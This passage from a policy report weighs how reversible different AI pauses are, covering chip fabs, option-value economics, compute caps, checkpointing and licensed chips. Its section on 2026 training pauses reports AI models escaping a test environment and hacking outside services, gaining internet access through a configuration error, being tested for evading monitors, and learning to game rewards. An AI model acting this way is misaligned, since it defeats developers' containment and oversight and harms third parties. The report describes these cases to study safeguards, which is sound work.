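When Covid-19 arrived, the government spent more than $750 million to reserve capacity at the two plants still in the programme. Emergent's deal was worth $628 million, according to BioProcess International's *Emergent taking $180m hit as US Gov scraps CDMO contract*, though GAO counts only $506 million as spent. None of the plants met the surge target. The two with reserved capacity had to hire staff and set up quality systems while starting production. Emergent stopped production from April to July 2021 after one vaccine contaminated another, and it lost its contract that November.

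At $30 million to $60 million a year each, keeping three plants ready for eight years would have cost $720 million to $1.44 billion. The government spent about the lower figure on reserving capacity in a hurry. Steady funding might not have prevented the failures, though. The officials who blamed a lack of money had run the programme themselves, and the plants had never made vaccines on this scale. A halted fab would start from a better position because its engineers would have made the product before.

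### Stinger and other missiles

The US military keeps some weapons factories ready by ordering from them regularly. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine. The government quickly funded all four after Russia's invasion in 2022, but the factories responded very differently.

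| Missile | Orders before the invasion | What happened to production |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger (anti-aircraft) | No US order for 18 years | Missiles ordered in May 2022 not expected before mid-2026 |
| Javelin (anti-tank) | Line only minimally active | Up 14 per cent from 2022 to 2024 |
| GMLRS (artillery rocket) | More than 26,000 for the US Army and foreign partners, 2017–2021 | Up 40 per cent by 2024 |
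| PAC-3 MSE (air defence) | More than 1,000 for the US Army, 2015–2021 | More than doubled from 2022 to 2024 |

The Stinger contract was worth $624 million for 1,300 missiles and included money to replace obsolete parts and speed up production, according to the manufacturer, Raytheon (2022). The Army awarded the contract within 20 days of receiving the funds. But some parts of the seeker, which guides the missile to its target, were no longer sold, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired.

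Raytheon had not shut the line completely. It had restarted Stinger production seven times to fill foreign orders, but Loidolt notes that the foreign customers themselves supplied many of the rare parts. The orders therefore kept the factory running but did not maintain its supply chain. By July 2026, about two years before a successor was due to enter production, Raytheon was doubling Stinger production with the help of Dutch and German companies, according to Forecast International's *Sustaining the Stinger* (2026).

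The maker of PAC-3 MSE had started expanding its factory in 2019, and the programme office planned ahead for parts that would go out of production. Age may also explain some of the difference, since Stinger entered service in 1981 and PAC-3 MSE in 2015. Loidolt acknowledges that the four missiles are not a random sample. Still, regular orders gave suppliers a reason to stay and helped managers find weak points. A halt would rule out regular orders for AI chips, but governments could order permitted chips from the same lines or pay the fabs and their suppliers to produce test wafers.

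### Who would pay for idle chip factories?

If ten plants each needed $100 million a month, standby would cost $12 billion a year. That is small compared with the industry's normal income. According to IFP, Jensen Huang estimated in March 2026 that Nvidia would sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest generations of chips through 2027. But a halt would remove most of the industry's income, so somebody would have to decide who pays for standby.

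Factory owners might pay to keep their halted fabs warm for a while. *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (Micron, 2023) reports that Micron's chips cost it $1.4 billion more than it earned from them in fiscal 2023. Micron kept making them because it expected demand to recover. Owners of halted fabs would likewise keep paying as long as they expected a restart, and they would have good reason to lobby for an early one. If they stopped expecting one, they would let the plants go cold, even if the government still wanted the option to restart them.

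Chip designers and cloud companies could pay to reserve future capacity. Nvidia already does this and had booked more than half of TSMC's advanced packaging for 2026. In return, they would expect to be supplied first after the pause, so smaller buyers and public laboratories might have to wait. The companies that had reserved capacity would also join the lobby for an early restart.

Companies that own installed AI chips would have the opposite incentive, because scarcity makes those chips more valuable. The typical rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, according to IFP. A government could tax some of this gain to pay for standby. But companies that profited from the shortage would want the halt to last and would care little whether the fabs could restart quickly.

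If governments order the halt, they are the obvious ones to pay for readiness, and they can weigh benefits and dangers that companies ignore. But readiness has to compete with more visible needs in each annual budget. HHS had plants, contracts and a clear purpose, and still could not secure regular funding. Sharing the cost internationally would be even harder. Most of the relevant factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, and China would be unlikely to help keep them ready if it expected to be refused their chips.

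How a government pays companies also affects how ready their plants are. A company on a fixed monthly fee could increase its profit by neglecting maintenance, and it would lose the fee when the pause ended. HHS found it hard to judge plants that were not making anything. A government could pay part of a fab's fee only if the fab regularly produced a batch of test wafers with a good yield. Inspectors would have to be there anyway to make sure the fab destroyed the wafers.

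## The value of keeping the choice open

Paying to keep a fab ready makes sense only if somebody may later want to restart it. A government that orders a halt while unsure of the danger therefore has to estimate the value of keeping that choice open until more is known, even though it may never use it. Economists call this option value, and they first worked it out for forests and roads.

### The forest and the ring road

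The idea goes back to two papers from 1974. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop land and when to preserve it. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, looked at a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. In both problems, people can undo only one of the choices. They can leave the forest alone and still build the road later, but once they build it they cannot get the old forest back.

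One of the original authors restated the argument in two periods, in Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Let B₁ be the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second. B₂ depends on θ, which stands for whatever the owner does not know at the start but learns before the second period. If the owner develops the land at once, the expected value is

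V(develop) = B₁(develop) + E[B₂(develop, θ)]

where E is the average over the possible values of θ. If the owner waits, it is

V(wait) = B₁(wait) + E[max{B₂(develop, θ), B₂(preserve, θ)}]

The "max" is inside the average because the owner chooses after learning θ. An owner who forgot about the learning would compare two averages instead, and would value waiting at

V*(wait) = B₁(wait) + max{E[B₂(develop, θ)], E[B₂(preserve, θ)]}

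The option value is V(wait) − V*(wait). It is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the answer does, on average, at least as well as someone who chooses before.

The same reasoning applies to dismantling a fab. Suppose a government has stopped a fab, and running it in the next period is equally likely to bring a net benefit of 8 or a net harm of 10. If the government will know which before it has to decide, it will run the fab only in the good case, so keeping the fab intact is worth half of 8, or 4. All of that is option value, because the average outcome of running the fab is −1, and a government that looked only at averages would see no value in keeping it. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

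Waiting is sometimes the wrong choice. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says that an investor should commit once deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. If leaving the fab intact carried an expected harm of more than 4, for example because somebody might seize it and restart it secretly, the government should dismantle it.

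### Slow to close and slow to reopen

Factory owners face the same problem when they invest their own money. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, and Fisher shows that the option value in their theory is formally the same as in the forest problem.

Suppose a ban has ended and the owner of a cold fab can restart it for $1.5 billion. The fab would earn $150 million in the first year. After that it would earn either $250 million or $50 million every year, with equal chances, and the owner will know which in a year's time. The average of the two is $150 million a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a steady income is worth ten times its annual amount, so the later income is worth $1.5 billion and the restarted fab is worth $1.65 billion in total. That is $150 million more than the restart costs, and the usual rule is to go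 ahead.

The owner does better by waiting. In the good case, restarting next year yields a net gain of $1.25 billion, and in the bad case the owner leaves the fab closed and loses nothing. Since the two cases are equally likely, waiting is worth half of $1.25 billion, discounted by a year, or $568 million. The owner gives up a year of profit to avoid an even chance of spending $1.5 billion on a fab worth about a third of that.

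Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, works out when a firm that may open and close several times should do each. Let c be the yearly running cost, k the cost of opening, l the cost of closing and r the interest rate. Under simple accounting, the firm should open when revenue rises above c + rk and close when it falls below c − rl. Dixit shows that the revenue that triggers opening should be higher than c + rk, and the revenue that triggers closing lower than c − rl, because each move gives up the chance to wait and see.

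Suppose a fab costs $1 billion a year to run, $1.5 billion to restart and nothing to close. The interest rate is 5 per cent, and revenue moves at random, with no trend and a volatility of 20 per cent a year. Under simple accounting, the owner would reopen the fab when annual revenue rose to $1.075 billion and close it when revenue fell to $1 billion. Dixit's equations put these thresholds at about $1.52 billion and $730 million. The owner would therefore accept losses of up to $270 million a year before closing the fab, and pass up apparent profits of up to $445 million a year before reopening it. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that real firms behave in much this way.

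When revenue is between the two triggers, an open fab stays open and a closed one stays closed. This is called hysteresis, an effect that remains after its cause has gone. If a ban closes a fab that was taking in $1.2 billion a year, and it could take in the same amount when the ban ends, the owner will leave it closed, even though it would have kept running without the ban. So lifting a ban may not bring all the capacity back. After a worldwide halt, a shortage of chips would probably push revenue well above the reopening trigger, at least for a while. But a government that ended a national halt might have to pay part of the restart cost or promise orders to get fabs reopened.

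Cutting the restart cost tenfold, from $1.5 billion to $150 million, would narrow the gap between the triggers by only a little more than half. The triggers would then be about $1.19 billion and $850 million.

*The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* contrasts Dixit's 1989 model, in which idle equipment rusts at once, with the 1994 book, in which an owner can mothball it, as a chip maker might maintain an idle fab. In the book's model, the owner has separate revenue thresholds for mothballing, reactivating and scrapping. As revenue falls, the owner mothballs first and scraps only if revenue falls much further. If upkeep is expensive, or reactivating costs nearly as much as rebuilding, the owner skips mothballing.

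### A two-period example

These owners care about revenue, whereas a government that halts AI chips is also worried about harm. A small example shows how that changes the choice. AI-chip production is dangerous with probability q, and after the first period everyone learns whether it is dangerous. Before then, the government must choose one of three policies.

Under a slowdown, the fabs keep making chips. If production proves dangerous, the chips already made do 10 units of harm because nobody can recall them, so the expected harm is 10q. A halt with warm capacity prevents this harm but costs 3 in upkeep, whether production proves safe or dangerous. A cold shutdown also prevents the harm and needs no upkeep. The plant restarts only if production proves safe, and restarting costs 5, so the expected cost is 5(1 − q).

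| Chance that production is dangerous (q) | Slowdown | Warm halt | Cold shutdown | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | Slowdown |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | Slowdown or warm halt |
| 0.35 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.25 | Warm halt |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Warm halt or cold shutdown |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | Cold shutdown |

The slowdown costs least when q is below 0.3, the warm halt when q is between 0.3 and 0.4, and the cold shutdown when q is above 0.4. A government that is fairly sure of the danger shouldn't pay to keep the fabs ready, because it will probably never restart them, and one that is fairly sure of safety shouldn't stop them.

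The warm halt is cheapest only in a narrow range of q. Without that option, the government would switch from the slowdown to the cold shutdown at q = 1/3, where both cost 3.33. If upkeep rose slightly, from 3 to 3.5, the warm halt would not be cheapest at any value of q.

The example also leaves out the output lost during a halt. Suppose the chips not made during a halt would have been worth 1 more than those made under the slowdown if production is safe. This adds 1 − q to the cost of both kinds of halt. The slowdown is then the best choice up to about q = 0.36, while the border between the two halts stays at 0.4. With a large enough loss of output, the warm halt would never be the best choice.

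The comparison also assumes that the government can estimate q. Experts disagree widely about the danger from AI, and a government that can only place q between 0.1 and 0.6 could justify any of the three policies. It might still prefer the warm halt because its cost is certain. The warm halt costs 3 across that range, while the slowdown could cost up to 6 on average and the cold shutdown up to 4.5. This preference reflects caution, which the comparison of expected costs does not include.

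### If the answer comes late or never

Suppose it takes two periods to find out whether production is dangerous. The slowdown now costs 20q, because the fabs make twice as many chips before anyone knows, and the warm halt costs 6. If restarting is no harder after two periods than after one, the cold shutdown still costs 5(1 − q), which is at most 5. The slowdown is then cheapest below q = 0.2 and the cold shutdown above it. The warm halt is never the cheapest option once the answer takes more than about 1.17 periods. The earlier break-even rule for standby follows the same pattern.

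But a longer shutdown usually does more damage. If the restart loss doubled to 10 over two periods, all three costs would also double, and the original borders of 0.3 and 0.4 would return. How well a warm halt compares with the other options when learning is slow therefore depends on how fast a closed plant loses its staff and suppliers.

Option value disappears if the government can never learn whether production is safe. The OECD says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Without that chance, the government has to decide on the odds it already has. Suppose production would be worth 4 in the safe case and do harm of 10 in the dangerous one, and q is the probability of the dangerous case. The government should then allow production if 4(1 − q) is greater than 10q, or q is below about 0.29. Otherwise it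 should close the fabs for good, since keeping them ready to restart would waste money when no new information could lead it to reopen them.

In all these models, people learn as time passes, whatever the government does. With AI, what they learn may depend on what the government allows. If the only way to find out whether more capable systems are dangerous is to build them, a halt delays that discovery along with any harm. A halt in chip production is less likely to delay learning than a ban on training, because researchers can still run experiments on the chips already installed. The delay would be greater for questions that only much larger computers could answer.

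### Irreversible on both sides

Advice to keep options open does not by itself favour either continuing or pausing chip production. The OECD notes that a policy can have irreversible costs as well as irreversible benefits, and gives fishing fleets as a common example of equipment that owners cannot easily put to another use. A long pause can likewise do lasting damage to the chip industry. Production also has permanent effects, because developers can use the new chips to train models that people may copy or use to do harm.

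In the two-period example, a slowdown keeps the factories running but doesn't prevent the first period's chips from being made, while a cold shutdown prevents those chips but puts the factories at risk. Only the warm halt, which costs 3 units in upkeep, keeps both choices open by preventing the chips while protecting the factories.

Neither kind of irreversibility is absolute. Governments could register chips, as in the hardwired pause proposal, and later remove them from service. If a recall could prevent half the harm, the slowdown would cost 5q instead of 10q. The slowdown would then be the cheapest option up to q = 0.5 and the cold shutdown would be the cheapest above that, so the warm halt would never be the cheapest. A reliable register of chips therefore strengthens the case for a slowdown, because it makes a mistake easier to correct. However, a recall does nothing about a model already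 trained and copied.

### When learning favours commitment

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows that a government that expects to learn more should stay more flexible in some cases, but not in all.

Epstein asks whether expecting better evidence changes a person's first decision. He compares two people with the same initial uncertainty who each make a decision, receive some evidence and then decide again, but one expects better evidence than the other. In an all-or-nothing choice, expecting better evidence can only weaken the case for the irreversible act. Similarly, a planner who decides how much farmland to pave for highways, and can never turn highways back into farms, paves less at first when they expect better evidence.

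In the planner's problem, being able to distinguish two possible findings matters to the first decision only if they would lead to different decisions in the second period. A government that stops chip production to learn should therefore ask in advance which results would make it restart. If no possible result of a study would lead it to lift the ban, the study may be useful for other reasons, but it adds nothing to the value of being able to restart.

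Better information about future investment returns can lead people to save more, because they can make better use of the money. It can also lead them to worry less and spend more now, because it improves their prospects. Epstein finds that the first effect is stronger for people with a low aversion to risk and the second for people with a high one. A government with a good warning system could reason like the more risk-averse savers and allow more production now, but only if it could still prevent the harm after the warning came.

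In the factory example, a firm orders machines first and hires workers later. Learning more about the price of its product before hiring can lead the firm to order more machines, even though the order is irreversible. Suppose output is K^(1/4) × L^(1/2), where K is machines and L is labour, and the price will be 1 or 3 with equal chances. A firm that learns the price before hiring orders 56 per cent more machines than one that learns it only after hiring. It can hire many workers when the price is high and few when it is low, so each machine earns more on average. If labour could very easily replace machines, the firm that learns the price before hiring would order fewer machines instead.

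Economists still disagree about how common such exceptions are. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that learning favours flexibility in more situations than Epstein's result suggested, including some where the benefits in one period depend on what happened in another. But it finds that the effect fails for people who are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

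Making AI chips looks most like paving farmland, because chips made in the first period limit the choice in the second. That is a reason to make fewer chips when good evidence is on its way. Keeping a fab is more like ordering machines, because the government can use the fab to benefit from good news. The prospect of learning can therefore be a reason to make fewer chips and to spend more on the factories that could make them, which is roughly what a warm halt does.

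### Calero's case for adjustable limits

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), Felipe Calero argues for limits that governments can tighten or loosen to adjust the speed of a slowdown. He is unsure whether a slowdown is or ever will be desirable, and asks how to design one if it is.

The argument rests on what he calls critical windows, the levels of AI capability at which preparation does the most good, just before systems become seriously dangerous. At these levels, safety researchers can experiment on systems close to the ones they are worried about and use them to help with the work. A slowdown should buy as much useful time as possible inside such a window. Extra time also has a downside, since it gives thieves longer to steal a model.

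Nobody knows exactly where a window begins, so a government cannot time a fixed pause to fit it. A pause that comes too early falls when preparation is less productive, and it stops people from finding out where the window is. Once it ends, development rebounds as developers use the overhang that built up.

An early pause can backfire. Suppose capability rises by one point a year and the critical window runs from 3 to 4, so the world normally spends a year in it. A government pauses progress for six months at 2.8, just before the window. Developers then catch up completely over the next year, so capability rises at 1.5 points a year and they pass through the window in eight months instead of twelve. If the government had instead halved the rate of progress from 2.8 until 4, the world would have had two years in the window. Calero does not expect developers to catch up completely, so the real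 loss would be less than four months.

The rebound also depends on how long the restriction lasts. In a slowdown of several years, developers might buy fewer chips, and chip makers would then learn and invest less. Calero thinks this could shrink the overhang, though he is not confident. A long restriction on the use of chips could therefore partly slow their production, even if the fabs themselves are not restricted.

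His main proposal is to cap the total computing each company can use for research and development in a year. A tax would rise as a company approached its cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing they can manage faster progress safely. He also suggests a tax on the use of the most capable models, in case AI causes mass unemployment. He leaves out chip factories because he thinks restricting them would cause overwhelming collateral damage.

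An adjustable limit on chip production would have some of the same advantages as a cap on computing, and slowing a fab would avoid much of the damage of a long halt. But a change in the number of wafers a fab may start would not affect deliveries for three to four months, while a cap on computing takes effect the same day.

### Lobbying and inspection

Companies can also lobby to loosen an adjustable limit, and each review gives them another chance. A company held back by a cap knows what it would gain from a higher one, while the benefits of caution are spread over everybody. If a government reviewed a limit every three months, and each review had an independent 5 per cent chance of ending in a harmful concession, the limit would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting five years intact. With one review a year, the chance would be 77 per cent. Taxes can weaken even without lobbying, and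 Calero accepts that they slow companies less as the companies become willing to pay more for computing.

He suggests setting a schedule in advance, or using automatic triggers that tighten the limits when a measure of AI progress crosses a threshold. This would leave fewer decisions open to pressure. However, the point of an adjustable limit is to let a government respond to new evidence, so it would want some power to override the schedule, and companies would lobby it to use that power.

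Frequent changes to production limits can also discourage investment in factories. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, so stable and credible policy is important for a government that wants to encourage it. A chip maker that expects a new limit every few months has good reason to delay ordering machines. Even a loose limit might then reduce future capacity by more than the government intended. A predictable halt with a known end date could be easier to plan for.

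A complete stop is also easier to verify. If governments ban all new AI chips, a single newly made chip proves a violation, whereas if they allow production at half speed, inspectors have to count the chips. Suppose a group of fabs is allowed to make 50,000 chips a month and inspectors can measure output to within 5 per cent. The fabs could hide 2,500 chips a month, or 30,000 a year. If each were as powerful as an H100, that would be three times the threshold of about 10,000 given earlier for detecting a hidden training run.

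Limits on research computing are even harder to check because, as Calero concedes, this work is spread over many experiments, whereas a large training run is a single job. A dishonest company could record research as ordinary use of its models, or split itself into several companies, each with its own cap. Calero would rely partly on companies' internal records and on the limit for single training runs, which are harder to disguise. Those records would be much less reassuring to a rival government than to a domestic regulator.

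Calero also accepts that a complete pause could be right if harm rises suddenly with capability instead of gradually, or if preparation would take so long that even slow progress would not leave enough time. It could also be right if there are no good early signs of danger, because a government that adjusted its limits to the evidence would not know when to tighten them. He thinks the best policy may combine the two approaches by slowing down on the way into a critical window, pausing there for a while and then letting capabilities grow slowly again.

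## Pausing the use of chips: training runs and data centres

Calero's caps would limit what companies do with chips they already own. A government could go further and stop all frontier training while leaving the chips installed. This pause would take the least work to undo of those considered so far, because developers already prepare every large training run for sudden stops.

### Saving and reloading a run

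During training, the computers regularly save a checkpoint, which holds everything they need to resume later: the model's weights, the running averages that determine the size of the next adjustments, the step number and the position in the training data. A common format takes about 14 bytes per weight, so a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights takes about 14 terabytes. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing one copy costs less than $300 a month, while keeping an idle chip factory ready to restart could cost $100 million a month.

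Operators can stop a training run on purpose with almost no lost work by letting the current step finish, saving a checkpoint and ending the job. If the run fails unexpectedly, they lose whatever the cluster did since the last checkpoint. One broken chip can stop thousands of others because the chips work in step with one another.

To resume a paused training run, operators first check the hardware. They run calculations with known answers on each chip, test the links between chips and replace faulty machines. Then they load the checkpoint, which they can divide up differently if the number of chips has changed, and watch the model's error over the next steps to make sure it continues from its level before the pause.

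Operators choose how often to save by weighing the time a save takes against the work a failure would destroy. A rule that John Young published in 1974 puts the best interval at roughly

τ = √(2CM)

where C is the time the run stands still for each save and M is the average time between failures.

Meta has published unusually full figures for M. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. Of these, 47 were planned, for jobs such as firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Staff had to do significant work by hand only three times, because software handled the other restarts. The cluster still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. If each save held up the run for ten seconds, then under Young's rule Meta would save about every eight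 minutes and lose about four minutes of work in an average failure.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reports an even better result in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), with 97 per cent useful time in a three-month run on 9,600 chips. Today's largest clusters are much bigger. With 100,000 chips as reliable as Meta's, something would break about every half hour, so a developer would need to be very good at restarting to finish a model.

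Developers sometimes go back to an old checkpoint by choice. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that an unreleased model was learning to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began.

These interruptions lasted minutes or days. Over several years, a checkpoint does not decay, but the chips, software and staff around it change. Better algorithms may also make starting a new run more sensible than finishing the old one. A government could also order developers to delete their checkpoints, which would be equivalent to dismantling a fab because developers would have to repeat all the training done so far.

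### What idle chips cost

Suppose a company owns 100,000 AI chips that cost $50,000 each, including a share of the servers and network, and writes them off over four years. The cluster cost $5 billion and loses about $3.4 million of its value a day. If the chips sit idle for two weeks, the company loses about $48 million. It saves at most about $200,000 a day in electricity, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip and $60 per megawatt-hour.

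The loss is larger than the write-off if the chips could have earned more than they cost. At the H200 rental price of $4.00 an hour given earlier, 100,000 chips would bring in $9.6 million a day, or $134 million in two weeks.

However, during a ban on training, the company can still use the chips to run finished models and sell inference. If 70 per cent of the chips are used this way at the usual price, the two-week loss falls from $48 million to about $14 million when measured as write-off on unused chips, or from $134 million to $40 million when measured as lost rent. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times in September that companies could keep serving customers with existing models during a pause in new development. One of them, Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, did not expect a material slowdown in growth.

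In a report on AI systems that automate AI research, IFP proposes a slowdown meant to bring about this switch. Governments would define which research is dangerous and set thresholds. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move its chips and staff to inference, new applications or safety research. It could keep most of its income, at least if it were the only one to switch. If every developer offered its training chips for inference in the same month, prices would probably fall.

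Switching to inference can also make it harder to resume training, because the developer has to cut off customers who have come to rely on the chips or find other machines. If a company rented out its cluster on one-year contracts during a two-week pause, training on that cluster would stop for much longer than two weeks. Restarting H20 production at TSMC ran into the same problem, because other products had taken the chip's place on the production line.

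Income from inference does not replace lost research time. If the next model would add $1 billion a month to profits and the company never made up the lost time, a two-week delay would cost about $460 million, nearly ten times the write-off on idle chips. The actual loss depends on the company's rivals. If they pause too, the company keeps its place in the market and receives most of the income later.

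Staff time can cost nearly as much as idle hardware. A thousand researchers who each cost $1 million a year would cost $38 million over two weeks, but a company can usually give them other work. During a longer pause, people who joined a company to train frontier models may leave for one that still does.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

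| Company and start | What stopped | Length | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most RL resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | RL and internal inference on its frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
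| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Still delayed |

OpenAI's summer pauses followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining jobs one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed changes first. It gave safety research priority in the move to more secure systems.

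The largest run had to wait longer, until OpenAI had used smaller runs to test its safeguards and study the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

OpenAI did not put a figure on the loss, but said that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring continues to take up computing power after the restart. OpenAI estimates the amount at roughly 20 per cent of that used by the inference being monitored. If half of a 100,000-chip cluster were doing inference under such monitoring, the company would need the equivalent of another 10,000 chips.

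Anthropic's summer pause covered the riskier of the simulated environments in which its models practise. Over several weeks, the company built a detector for models trying to escape from a test or probe their surroundings. At the end of August, some environments were still on hold, either for human review or for a better version of the detector. Anthropic did not say what the pause cost.

The company had already done a similar review in April, when it stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and returned each of those to use only after fixing it. This resembles requalification in a fab, except that engineers checked training tasks rather than machines.

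OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. To test its repairs, the company had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

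Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted the current delay to allow for better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei will extend it if he is not satisfied with the progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are moving. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time.

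StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had told investors about the delay before it sold shares to the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, says the company's prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The post adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when training begins. Similarly, OpenAI announced its October restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

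Anthropic will also try a short, recurring pause. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produced such a model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research about 16 per cent of the time, and a 90-day wait would keep it out all of the time.

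In each of the completed pauses, the company could have reloaded its models long before it chose to. The companies spent most of the time on security repairs and tests, so the length of each pause depended largely on the conditions for resuming. A government that suspended training would likewise have to say what evidence would end the suspension and who would judge it. These cases are weaker evidence about a long or complete ban, because each company continued other research and kept the power to decide when to restart.

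### When a half-built data centre stops

A pause on building data centres is harder to undo than a pause on training. During a long stop, a developer may lose its contractors, permits, equipment orders or promised connection to the electricity grid.

Of the approvals a data centre needs, the grid connection is often the most valuable. Large customers usually wait in a queue while the grid company studies whether its lines can supply them, and they may have to pay deposits and show progress to keep their places. A developer that misses a deadline because of a ban could have to reapply. A government can prevent this by suspending the deadlines, but that would reserve power for a site that may never open while a factory or a housing estate waits behind it.

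Cancelling equipment orders during a ban can delay a data centre by much longer than the ban itself. Suppose a data centre has 12 months of work left when a one-year ban begins, and its transformers are due in six months. If the developer accepts the transformers and stores them, it can finish 12 months after the ban ends. If it cancels the order to save money and reorders when the ban ends, and the new transformers take 30 months to arrive and six months to install, it finishes 36 months after the ban ends, three years later than originally planned.

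Keeping the orders costs money too. A developer that has borrowed $2 billion at 8 per cent interest for an unfinished site pays $160 million a year while the site earns nothing. It may also have to pay contractors to stay available. Contractors it lets go will take other jobs, and when a national ban ended, all the developers would try to hire them back at the same time.

A pause that covers only new approvals avoids most of this damage, because work continues on sites that already have permission, but it takes effect late. If a data centre takes two years to build, a ban on approvals throughout 2027 would do almost nothing to slow AI that year and would leave a gap in new openings in 2029. That gap would come even if researchers established during 2027 that the danger was small.

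Developers can also avoid New York's moratorium by building in other states. A local ban may therefore have little effect on the national supply of computing power but permanently drive projects out of the state. IFP objects to broad bans on data centres because they not only slow AI research but also prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems. A ban on training would still allow those other uses.

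Neither kind of building pause stops chip factories. New chips would go elsewhere or into storage, and owners could install the stored ones quickly once they had buildings and power. These stored chips would be another form of overhang, and its size would depend on how many chips buyers would order without anywhere to put them.

### Chips that need permission to run

Governments could also make a halt in use reversible by requiring the security circuits mentioned earlier, which stop a chip unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to work. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, makes stopping the default because an "off" signal would not reach a chip that its owner had hidden and disconnected from the internet. Such a chip could not receive new permission either, so it would stop when its existing permission ran out.

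Each of the security circuits in Petrie's chip would renew its permission separately:

1. The circuit generates a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to an authoriser, who signs it with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to an allowance of permitted operations.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its share of the chip's work.

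Each licence is tied to a fresh random number, so an owner cannot reuse an old one. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an owner cannot save it up by switching chips off. The authoriser starts a pause by ceasing to issue licences and ends it by issuing them again, after which the chips work as before.

The length of a licence determines how quickly a pause takes effect. With licences that last a week, some chips could keep training for a week after the order. With hourly licences, the pause would begin almost at once, but an hour's failure in the authoriser's network would also stop legitimate work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give owners time to restore communications.

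Such a pause could become permanent if somebody accidentally destroyed every copy of the secret keys, because the chips could never run again. Petrie therefore recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different locations. Anyone who stole the keys could break the pause by authorising any chip that accepted them. Requiring several parties to approve each licence would reduce this danger.

Petrie estimates that each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip like the H100. They would be spread throughout the chip, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the parts they control. The design is meant to stop a well-funded group from secretly unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A government that had physical access to the chips, and perhaps helped make them, would be much harder to stop.

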